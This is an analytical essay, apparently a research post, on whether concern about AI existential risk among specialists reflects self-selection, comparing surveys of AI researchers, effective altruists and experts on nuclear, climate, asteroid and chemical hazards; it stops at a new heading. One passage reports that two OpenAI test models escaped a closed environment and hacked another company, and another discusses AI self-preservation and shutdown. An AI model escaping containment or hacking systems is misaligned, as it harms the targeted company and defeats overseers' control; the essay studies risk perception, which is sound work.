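Only following up with non-respondents can show directly what they think. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried this after a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They had asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs, and how good or bad the long-run effects would be. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

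Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to take part, and three did. The two from the group of highly cited AI authors expected such machines earlier than that group's average. The third, from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, expected them earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect AI later, but said that three people were too few for a confident judgement. They compared only dates, not estimates of risk. The 25 people who still refused may also resemble Dreyfus more than the three who took part do.

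The differences between the four groups are more informative. The table gives each group's mean probabilities for the best and worst of five possible outcomes.

| Group | Response rate | Extremely good | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 65% | 28% | 24% |
| Participants in a philosophy and theory of AI conference | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 20% | 8% |
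| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 31% | 6% |

Groups with higher response rates were more worried. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the people in those groups knew them, which probably explains the higher response rates. The uneven response rates also affected the overall result, because AGI conference participants were a fifth of the people invited but about two-fifths of the respondents. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would reduce the average probability of catastrophe from 18% to about 12%. A survey can therefore exaggerate concern even if, within each group, worried and unworried people are equally likely to respond.

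### People who would rather not build it

So far, AI researchers at large have served as the neutral comparison for the specialists, but they chose their field too. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone may decide not to help build it. AI researchers would then be unusually unworried about AI, as scientists in some other fields may be about their own technologies.

Suppose 100 students could all become AI researchers, and half of them put the risk at 20% and half at 2%. Ten of the worried students go into AI safety, ten go into ordinary AI research, and the other 30 choose another career. Of the unworried students, 40 go into ordinary AI research and ten do something else. The safety specialists' median is 20% and the ordinary researchers' median is 2%, even though the students were evenly divided at the start and nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Anyone who lowers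 the specialists' estimate to correct for selection should raise the ordinary researchers' estimate for the same reason.

It is hard to say how strong this effect is. Müller and Bostrom's results don't fit a simple version of it, because people at the AGI conferences, who were committed to the goal of general AI, gave the highest probability of catastrophe. They also gave a higher probability of an extremely good outcome than the most-cited authors did. They put the combined probability of the two extremes at 52%, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors. Perhaps the AGI conferences attracted people who expected AI to change everything, for better or worse, and who could therefore be worried about it and still want to build it.

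Researchers at companies and at universities also show no clear difference in how worried they are. AI Impacts found a median of at least 5% in both groups, and Karanam reports that about the same share of each named existential risk in the UCL survey. If fear kept people out of AI companies, or a company salary discouraged it, academics should be more worried. But academics may have gone through much the same selection when they took up AI, so comparing the two groups can't rule out selection. A better test would be to ask people who turned down or left AI research why they did.

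### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Safety specialists often explain the gap differently, saying that other researchers haven't studied the problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this in a survey of 111 people, most of them academics. Field asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

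One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (a correlation of −0.23), or that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (−0.30). The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

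Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, AI researchers in general underestimate the risk because they don't know the arguments, and the specialists' estimates deserve more weight.

But people could also read the literature because they were already worried, while sceptics stop reading before they learn the terms. This self-selection would produce the same correlations even if no argument had persuaded anyone.

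The correlations are also weak, and the safety researchers in the sample could explain much of them. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the respondents, and most of them came from a fellowship that Field also took part in. They disagreed more strongly than everyone else that catastrophic risks are overstated, by about 1.5 standard deviations. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents.

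A small experiment in the survey tested more directly whether sceptics were unconcerned because they hadn't heard the arguments. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. If sceptics only lacked the arguments, the warnings should have changed their minds. Concern rose slightly, but too little to show that the texts had any effect. However, a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final part of the survey.

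AI Impacts' much larger sample also counts against a strong version of the ignorance explanation, in which sceptics are sceptical because they haven't considered the problem. People who had thought about it very little gave the same median estimate as the whole sample, although theirs should have been much lower if the explanation were right. People who had thought about it a lot gave similar or only somewhat higher estimates. But thinking about the social effects of AI isn't the same as knowing the technical arguments, so familiarity may still make some difference.

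Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about standard machine-learning ideas. A sceptic could argue from this that worry comes from not knowing how AI works, but the evidence for that would be as weak as the evidence that unfamiliarity makes people less concerned.

About 77% of respondents, including most of those outside AI safety, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only around 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and Field acknowledges that those already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

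### The letter from AI company staff

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signatories said that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, with a real risk that progress accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

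This looks like unusually good evidence, because the signatories seem to be speaking against their own financial interest. Many AI company employees own shares in their employer, which could lose value if development slowed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* includes a comment from an OpenAI signatory, who wrote that companies and countries have an interest in accelerating as hard as they can, even if that is bad for humanity. If money made people play down the danger, we would expect these companies' staff to be the least likely to warn about it.

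But signing required little sacrifice. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. Any slowdown would also apply to competitors, and might help the leading companies stay ahead. Signing also didn't mean defying an employer, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both companies made supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment.

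The signatories may also have started out more worried than their colleagues. Some people join AI companies because they fear AI and want to make it safer, and The Decoder notes that safety researchers are well represented among the signatories. Nobody has published how many employees saw the letter and decided not to sign. Google, Microsoft and Meta alone employ hundreds of thousands of people, although only a fraction work on advanced AI.

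However, most of the best-known signatories are not safety specialists. Of the 20 listed first, only three have safety, alignment, risk or resilience in their job titles, although a few of the others also do safety research. The 20 include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, whose job is largely to make AI more capable. If people worked on building AI only because they thought it safe, these scientists would have been the least likely to sign.

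Recent events probably affected the signers too. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a closed environment and hacked another company. Some people may have signed because of this news, which would be a response to evidence rather than a result of who chose to work in AI. Because the letter has a single date, it can't show how many of them would have signed a month before.

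The letter's wording also let people sign without endorsing a specific view of the risks, which the blogger thezvi praises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter doesn't mention extinction, and the signatories' comments vary widely. One OpenAI researcher wrote of a "deadly race" in which humanity must coordinate to survive. A Google employee thought that deliberately controlling the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because they thought a plan was better than panic in a crisis.

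The letter is therefore good evidence that concern about losing control of AI extends well beyond safety teams, but it can't show what share of AI company staff are concerned or how likely they think a catastrophe is. An anonymous survey of everyone in the companies' research departments could measure both, and would be more useful if it included a question about why each person had joined.

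## Specialists in nuclear, climate, asteroid and chemical hazards

If self-selection leads people to exaggerate the danger they study, specialists in other hazards should exaggerate theirs too. Nuclear war is a useful comparison with AI because it is an older subject and most people who work on it presumably didn't come to it through effective altruism. Climate change, asteroids and chemicals are also useful comparisons because their specialists have more data or work with the technology that causes the danger.

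### How likely nuclear experts think a catastrophe is

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. FRI ran the study with the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk.

| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers |
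|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Members of the public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' estimate is five times the superforecasters' but half the public's. The public sample may be unusually worried, since FRI originally recruited it through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in world news and geopolitics. But the nuclear experts' estimate in the 2022 tournament also fell between those of the superforecasters and the public.

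In an older survey, from 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29% that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, almost the same as the 30% given by 23 non-experts who followed current affairs. The survey was part of the research behind Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues' *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The groups were small, so the close match could be luck. Still, in all three studies the nuclear experts were no more worried than ordinary people. The superforecasters stand out for their low estimates.

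Superforecasters may be right to stand out, but their estimates vary. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated, in March 2022, the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their highest estimate was four million times their lowest. Medians are steadier than individual answers, but they can also be inconsistent. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, the superforecasters in Williams and colleagues' study gave only a 1% chance of a nuclear disaster about one-eightieth as deadly by 2045.

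Past forecasts of nuclear war are weak evidence of which group is more accurate. In a 2005 survey, 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened. Someone who had said 2% would have given that outcome a probability of 98%, compared with the specialists' 80%, so it favours the lower estimate by only about 1.2 to 1.

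### Who took part

Williams and colleagues emailed 514 experts and advertised through professional networks. Of the 239 people who registered an interest, 171 were eligible because they had either five years of relevant work experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The 110 who finished the first survey were at most about a fifth of those who had heard about it.

The team asked prospective participants to suggest two people who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. This was a sensible way to avoid recruiting a single circle of friends, but it probably did less to attract people who object to putting any probability on nuclear war, who could be more or less worried than the participants. Williams and colleagues say the field has generally been cautious about making such estimates.

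The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. About 69% of the experts and 93% of the superforecasters were men, and the experts were younger. The experts' forecasts did not vary significantly with age, but a difference between men's and women's forecasts could account for some of the gap between the groups.

### Experts on their own region

One part of the study tests the self-selection argument on a smaller scale. Each expert chose, based on their expertise, one of four possible conflicts to answer detailed questions about. Every participant also divided 100% among the conflicts that might be the main cause of a nuclear catastrophe, if one happened. An expert who was pessimistic about every conflict could not raise every share, so the shares reflect only how dangerous the expert thought each conflict was compared with the others.

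| Conflict | Experts who chose it | Their median share | Other experts' median share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 56 | 25% | 20% |
| India and Pakistan | 27 | 15% | 15% |
| Korean Peninsula | 15 | 28% | 20% |
| China and the USA | 12 | 15% | 10% |

Experts gave a somewhat larger share to their own conflict in three of the four cases, but only the difference for Korea was statistically significant. The largest ratio was 1.5. A share of 20% can rise at most fivefold, so these ratios were more limited than the gap between experts and superforecasters, but they could easily have reached two.

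This suggests that specialists favour their own subject over a neighbouring one only mildly. It doesn't rule out stronger self-selection into the wider field. Someone who studies Korea and someone who studies Russia may both have gone into nuclear policy because they feared nuclear war, and comparing them can't reveal a fear they share. It is also unclear why the Korea specialists gave their region more weight, and they may know something about it that their colleagues don't.

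### Where experts and superforecasters disagree

General pessimism poorly explains the fivefold gap, because the experts did not give higher probabilities for everything. They put the chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030 at 25%, while the superforecasters put it at 30%. For any other new nuclear state, the experts said 1% and the superforecasters 5%. The two groups were fairly close on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, which the experts put at 25% and the superforecasters at 19%.

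The experts and superforecasters differed far more about accidental detonations and mistaken launches. For a weapon exploding by 2030 without any order from a leader, the experts' median probability was 1% and the superforecasters' was 0.05%. For a launch by a country that wrongly believes it is under attack, the medians were 1.3% and 0.1%. People who study failures of warning and control systems may find such failures easier to imagine, or they may know better how often these systems have nearly failed, but the survey data don't show which explanation is right.

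The gap apparently doesn't come from different views on nuclear doctrine either. Williams and colleagues asked participants how robust they thought nuclear deterrence was, whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation, and whether total disarmament was a desirable goal. They found no significant difference between the experts' answers and the superforecasters', although with 41 superforecasters they could have missed a moderate one.

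If experts become more worried the longer they work in the field, those with the longest careers should give the highest estimates. But experience was not significantly related to estimates of catastrophe. This is some evidence against gradual socialisation, though the entry requirements excluded people in their first two years, when opinions might change most. Experts who worked for advocacy organisations tended to give higher estimates, and those with government ties lower ones, but these differences were not significant, because the groups were small.

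The study also bears on Clancy's idea that people who predict others' answers well deserve more trust, but whether this favours low or high estimates of catastrophe depends on the question used to measure that skill. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the experts' median forecast of catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25%, compared with 2% for the best third. Williams and colleagues also asked participants to predict the experts' answers about events before 2030, and the experts who did this best generally gave higher estimates of catastrophe. This makes it more likely that the first result mainly reflects how far people's own opinions were from the median.

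### War and climate in the rankings

All of Williams and colleagues' forecasting questions concerned nuclear risk, so their study can't show whether nuclear experts consider it the greatest danger. The closest comparison for AI is the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, which asked different people about the same death toll. In that survey, 40% of the security experts saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050. Their median estimate must therefore have been below 5%, which was the nuclear experts' figure for nuclear weapons by 2045. These results are consistent with each field worrying more about its own subject, but the security experts might also have given a figure of 5% for nuclear war.

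Some surveys of broader groups do ask people to rank dangers. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports on a late-2025 survey of 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners by the Atlantic Council, an international affairs think tank. According to a Slovak news report (interez.sk, *450 „expertov" má predpoveď o roku 2036. Ich názor vás nepoteší*), 29.6% of respondents named war between great powers as the biggest threat to prosperity over the next ten years, and 17.4% named climate change.

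Groups with more varied backgrounds put climate first. In a United Nations survey with about 1,300 responses, people from government, business, civil society, academia and international organisations rated failure to address climate change the most important of 28 global risks (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN survey shows rising fears of major war*, 2026). The World Economic Forum's 2025 survey had a similar number of respondents from similar backgrounds, and they were most worried about extreme weather over the next ten years.

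People who study strategy ranked war first, while mixed groups ranked climate first, as the comparison claim predicts. The majority claim fails again, because fewer than a third of those who study strategy named war.

Geography could explain much of the difference between the surveys. About half of the Atlantic Council's respondents were American and more than a fifth were European. In the UN survey, respondents from Europe and North America also gave prominence to war and geopolitical tension, whatever their profession. The questions also differed. A war between great powers could ruin the world economy within ten years, whereas someone who calls climate change the most important risk may be thinking of the whole century. Asking strategists and other people from the same countries the same question would show how much profession matters.

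There is less evidence about climate scientists themselves. The mixed surveys show that concern about climate extends well beyond climate science, so climate scientists promoting their subject can't be the only reason it ranks first. But the surveys don't show whether climate scientists rank it even higher than others do, and the 2022 tournament had too few climate specialists to answer that question.

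Climate scientists could consider climate change the world's most important problem and still think it very unlikely to kill everyone, so a high rank wouldn't show what they think about extinction either. To find out whether they overestimate the danger, a survey would have to ask both them and scientists in other fields about a specific outcome, such as the number of deaths from famine by 2100.

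### What asteroid counts rule out

Asteroids differ from war and AI because astronomers can estimate a base rate for impacts, meaning how often they have happened in the past. Astronomers study the craters left by old impacts and use telescopes to find objects that could cause new ones.

Suppose the evidence suggests that an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity with extinction hits the Earth once every 100 million years on average. The chance of such an impact in any century is then one in a million. A specialist who put it at 1% would imply an impact every 10,000 years. Colleagues could point out that the craters and the fossil record show far fewer impacts than that, but an equally large exaggeration about AI would be much harder to refute.

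Asteroid specialists' routine work can also show that their subject is less dangerous than they thought. If astronomers find 95% of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth, and calculate that none of these will hit it in the next century, the remaining risk comes only from the other 5%. That risk is about a twentieth of the base rate, or one in 20 million.

Specialists can still exaggerate the risk from asteroids after counting them. Smaller impacts are more frequent, and how many people one would kill depends on how much dust it throws up, how far harvests fall, and whether countries share food. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a medium-sized impact this century is 1 in 5,000. Someone who thinks such an impact would end civilisation in one case out of 100 puts the risk of civilisation ending this way at 1 in 500,000, while someone who thinks it always would puts it at 1 in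 5,000, a hundred times higher. Specialists can also overrate the importance of their field without getting any probability wrong, for example by asking for more money than the risk justifies.

The 2022 tournament can't show whether asteroid specialists exaggerate the risk, because none of its expert groups specialised in asteroids. The astronomy forum poll can't either, because it asked enthusiasts to name a danger, not to estimate its probability.

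### Scientists and nuclear waste

Most of the specialists discussed so far study a danger. Others study or build the thing that might be dangerous, and their interest in it could make them less worried than other people.

For *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed five groups in Colorado and New Mexico around 1990. One group was scientists who belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and worked in physics, chemistry, engineering, geology, biology or medicine. Another was members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. The table gives the share of each group who saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in permanently storing nuclear waste, and the group's average score, from 1 to 10, for how critical it was that government reduce the risk from radioactive waste.

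| Group | People | "Extreme" or "a lot of" risk | Need for government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club members | 947 | 69% | 9.2 |
| General public | 1,098 | 56% | 8.5 |
| Business association members | 821 | 35% | 7.7 |
| State legislators | 98 | 27% | 7.3 |
| Scientists | 1,011 | 25% | 7.7 |

Between 61% and 75% of the scientists and Sierra Club members responded, depending on the state, so nonresponse bias is a smaller problem here than in the surveys of AI researchers.

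Sierra Club members gave the highest estimates, as one would expect of people who joined out of concern for the environment. They were more worried than the public about nuclear power, coal power, genetic engineering and handguns, but less worried about downhill skiing and the sweetener saccharin, so they were not simply more anxious in general.

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues corrected for a general fear of hazards by subtracting each person's average score for six other hazards from their score for radioactive waste. This nearly eliminated the difference between Sierra Club members and the public, with averages of 3.28 and 3.25. But two of the six hazards were nuclear and coal power, which environmentalists also oppose, so the correction removed some of the concern it was supposed to isolate. Using only the other four hazards, the gap is about 0.6 of a point, most of the original 0.8. Separating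 concern about one risk from general pessimism therefore requires comparison risks that the group has no other reason to fear.

The scientists were less worried than the public about nuclear waste, but they rated government action on nuclear power almost as critical as the public did (7.0 against 7.1) and action on coal power slightly more critical (5.9 against 5.4). Knowledge could explain this pattern more easily than loyalty to technology in general, as with the radiation experts who worry more than the public about X-rays and radon.

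Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, studied 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same sample, and found that life scientists tended to see more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. The physical scientists and engineers are closer to the technology, while life scientists study the living things it might harm.

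The differences between fields were statistically significant, but in a sample this large even small differences can be. If half of the sample were life scientists, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation would be enough for significance. The pattern also doesn't show why the fields disagree. People who are comfortable with nuclear technology may prefer physics, studying physics may make people comfortable with it, or physicists may know more about how engineers contain radiation.

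Politics is another possible cause. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, propose that some elite groups' concern about new technologies is partly a substitute for ideological criticism of American society. After controlling for other opinions, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that political ideology was related to perceived risk among legislators but not among scientists. Those opinions included beliefs about how close the world was to environmental disaster, which may themselves depend on ideology. The result is therefore evidence against a direct effect of ideology on scientists' perceived risk, but ideology could still have an indirect effect through those beliefs.

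Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also asked how people would react if a neutral source told them that nuclear waste was more dangerous, or less dangerous, than they had believed. In every group, including the scientists, people said they would be more willing to change their minds if the news was alarming. If they behave as they say, a community that hears equal amounts of good and bad news will gradually become more worried, a kind of socialisation that needs no pressure from other members. But the researchers did not check how people reacted to real news.

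### Chemicals, employers and risky experiments

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and the public, and found that toxicologists who worked in industry saw chemicals as less harmful than those in universities and government did. Knowledge of toxicology is a weaker explanation for this difference than for the gap between scientists and the public, because both groups were toxicologists. Their employers may have influenced their views, or people who already worried less about chemicals may have been more willing to work in industry.

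Researchers sometimes also judge the safety of their own experiments. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) discusses a particle collider that a US government laboratory started up in 2000. Critics feared that it might create a particle of "strange matter" that would eventually destroy the Earth. Under one risk model, the chance of this was at most 1 in 10,000. A safety report commissioned by the laboratory said that this left "a comfortable margin of error", and a later version lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000.

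Johnson calculates that a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone is equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths. When US agencies regulate private companies, they often consider acting at a one in a million chance of killing a single person. This suggests that the people who wanted to run the experiment accepted a risk limit they would have rejected from somebody else.

This doesn't show that the physicists underestimated the risk, because the figure was an upper limit and they may have had good reasons to think the true probability was almost zero. If they made a mistake, it was to treat a weak limit as reassuring. Johnson argues from psychology and economics that agencies are likely to misjudge the hazards they create themselves, but the collider alone doesn't show whether they overestimate or underestimate the probability.

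### Attraction to a danger or to a technology

These cases suggest that the direction of self-selection depends on what attracts people to a field. People drawn by concern about a danger, such as Sierra Club members, tend to rate it high, while those drawn by interest in a technology, such as physicists and industrial chemists, tend to consider it safer. An outsider therefore has to know why people joined a field to correct for self-selection.

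AI researchers are an exception, because they work on a technology, yet their median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%. Nuclear policy experts are also hard to classify, since some presumably entered the field because they feared nuclear war and others because strategy interested them.

The comparisons between experts and the public are also weaker than they look. Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed nine such studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had methodological flaws, and in later ones the groups also differed in social and demographic traits related to risk perception. For instance, a mostly male sample of physicists may give low estimates because men tend to, rather than because physicists do. Comparisons between scientists in different fields, or between toxicologists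 with different employers, avoid the largest differences in education, but the proportion of men may still vary between fields and jobs.

Good data on how often a hazard occurs seems to bring estimates of its risk closer together, at least among people who know the data. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters differed more about AI catastrophes than about natural pathogens, which have some historical record, and they did not differ about natural disasters. The public can still disagree with specialists about a well-measured risk, such as radon.

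However, extinction from natural disasters, the risk with the best data in these comparisons, is also by far the smallest. Experts and superforecasters may agree about it because they can count past events, or because everyone already knows it is tiny. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need a hazard that is both well measured and large, and specialists who chose to study it because they feared it.

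## Whether people bring the priority with them or acquire it

To correct for self-selection, an outsider needs to know what people believed when they entered a field and why they entered. If members already ranked AI first when they joined, their agreement mostly reflects who chose to join. If they changed their minds later, they may have learned something, conformed, or reacted to the news. Nobody in the LessWrong thread had a record of members' earlier beliefs, but some records exist for other groups.

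### Effective altruists who changed their priority

The effective altruism movement works on several problems, so its members can change their priority without leaving. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?*, matched the responses of 184 people who answered the movement's survey in both 2015 and 2017. By 2017, 36 of them (19.6%) had raised AI to a top or near-top priority, and seven (3.8%) had dropped it from that level. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 100,000 times.

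Thirty-five people stopped rating global poverty the top priority, and only 11 started to. The shift was smaller for top and near-top ratings combined. Seventeen people stopped giving poverty one of these ratings and nine started to, a difference that could easily be chance. So most of those who changed their minds about poverty apparently still thought it very important.

Hurford and Barnett don't report whether the people who gave poverty lower priority were the same ones who gave AI higher priority. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* comes closer, because it asked people whether their priority had changed since they first got involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said it had. Among the 784 who described their earlier priority, 57% named global poverty and 11% climate change. Just over half of the people whose priority had changed chose the long-term future when they had to pick one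 broad cause, a category that covers AI and other existential risks.

Among people who switched from global poverty or animal welfare, AI was also the most common new priority, though most chose other causes. One of the analysts confirmed in the discussion of the *EA Survey 2019 Series* that this result covers only people who changed priority. Many people had kept the priority they joined with, including 84% of those who chose global poverty in 2019.

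Among those who chose the long-term future, 55% had changed priority since joining, so the other 45% presumably already held theirs when they joined. The 55% probably overstates conversion, because someone who moved from nuclear security to AI also counts as having changed. Even so, selection by belief can't easily explain the priority of a group in which so many people remember arriving with a different one.

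It is less clear what changed their minds. Rethink Priorities found that highly engaged members were more likely to have changed priority. LessWrong members were about 20 percentage points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future, even after adjusting for other characteristics. Socialisation could explain both findings, but so could people getting more involved and starting to read LessWrong after they become worried about AI. People who had changed priority had been in the movement for 3.6 years on average, compared with 3.2 for the others. The difference would probably be larger if each year of membership steadily converted people.

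News about AI may also have contributed to the shift. Between the 2015 and 2017 surveys, a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players, and some people outside the movement presumably took AI more seriously afterwards. Without a matched group of outsiders, nobody can tell how much of the movement's shift would have happened anyway.

People can also change their priority without raising their estimate of the risk. One commenter on Hurford and Barnett's results, for example, valued work on AI mainly as an unusually powerful way to influence the long-term future.

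In the movement's 2024 survey, which had about 1,850 responses, AI shared first place with global health and poverty. About 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority, and 35% put AI at the very top, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. In 2015, global poverty was clearly ahead. Each survey covers only whoever responded that year, so the results don't show how many individuals changed their minds.

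### People who leave

The movement's averages could also have shifted towards AI because people with other priorities left, much as the transhumanist mailing list became more left-wing after most of its libertarians quit. In the 2019 survey, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason people gave for having become less interested in the movement, which is some evidence that this happens. These people still answered the movement's survey, so those who left completely may have disagreed more.

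Hurford and Barnett compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones, so departures can't account for the 36 people in the sample who raised AI's priority. But departures can make such changes look more typical than they are. Suppose that for each of the 184 people in the sample, there was another who answered in 2015 but had left or ignored the survey by 2017. The two groups together would show no net movement if 29 more of the missing people had turned away from AI than towards it. That is about one in six, which seems a lot but isn't impossible in a group made up partly of people who were drifting away.

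The survey organisers know about the problem. Rethink Priorities' *Engagement*, a note on statistical methods, warns that a trait can appear to predict involvement only because people without it have left or stopped filling in the survey. A participant in the discussion of the *EA Survey 2018 Series* makes a similar point about estimates of how long people stay in the movement, noting that someone who skips a survey may have left or may just have been busy.

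Hurford and Barnett noticed a further problem with comparing old and new members. In 2017, newcomers favoured global poverty more than veterans did, as one would expect if people join because of global poverty and later change their priorities. But in 2015, newcomers favoured it less than veterans did. The kind of people joining seems to have changed within two years, so a gap between veterans and newcomers may exist only because different kinds of people joined at different times.

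### An audience at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers before and after the event.

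The researchers adapted AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, telling people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The first survey had 129 respondents and the second had 113, and the researchers could match the answers of 89 people across both, about half the audience. Among these 89, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people (54) chose the same range both times. Twenty-nine gave a higher answer afterwards and six gave a lower one.

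The attendees were already far more worried than others when they arrived. Kestin and Soares also asked, in the same words as two earlier polls, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI had advanced a lot since those polls, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

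More surprisingly, attendees who had heard little about the arguments gave similar estimates before the talk to those who knew them well. This looks like selection by belief, with the talk attracting people who were worried before they had studied the arguments. They may have been worried about AI for other reasons, or the book's title may have put off people who found it absurd.

The people who knew least moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the arguments before.

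| How much they had heard before | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Learning would produce this pattern, because the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. Conformity could also produce it, because people with settled opinions may be harder to pressure. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to please the speaker, but does little to reduce the influence of sitting among people who seem convinced.

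Kestin and Soares also point out that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, which they interpret as a sign that these people had really updated their beliefs. I would expect someone who had understood a good argument to become more confident, but agreement from a group can have the same effect.

The average rise of 6.4 points leaves out 40 people who took only the first survey, some of whom may have left early because the talk didn't interest them. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would be 4.4 points. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, with no comparison audience and no later survey. The study therefore can't show whether a sceptical speaker would have moved people just as far in the other direction, or whether the change lasted a month.

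### Yudkowsky's change of view

Yudkowsky wanted to build advanced AI before he came to think it dangerous. In 1996, as a teenager, he wrote *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay that urged humanity to create something smarter than itself as soon as possible. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute to build such an AI. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he recalled having assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, an assumption he gave up gradually.

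Yudkowsky wrote the book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) midway through this change, when he was taking precautions but still meant to build an AI. It compares designing one with building a toll bridge. A cautious revenue forecaster should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. Yudkowsky argued that designers should likewise plan for an AI far more powerful than they expect.

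His interest in AI and his belief in its importance therefore came years before his fear of it. If surveyed in both 1996 and 2025, he might have named AI as the most important issue in the world each time, but his estimate of the probability of extinction would have changed hugely. Someone who is already convinced that a technology will transform the world only has to change their mind about whether the result will be good to rank it as the greatest threat.

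Pressure from a community worried about AI probably doesn't explain his change of view, because he largely created that community afterwards. His institute's original purpose also gave him a reason to remain optimistic. But both views made his work unusually important, so he had less to lose by changing his mind than someone who would have had to conclude that AI didn't matter.

One case can't show how often this happens. Yudkowsky's history is well known because he changed his mind and then persuaded others. Many people who shared his early enthusiasm may have considered the same arguments, rejected them and gone on building AI, but they had less reason to write about it. His recollections could also be unreliable, although the 1996 essay confirms that he was enthusiastic at first.

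### Philosophers of religion

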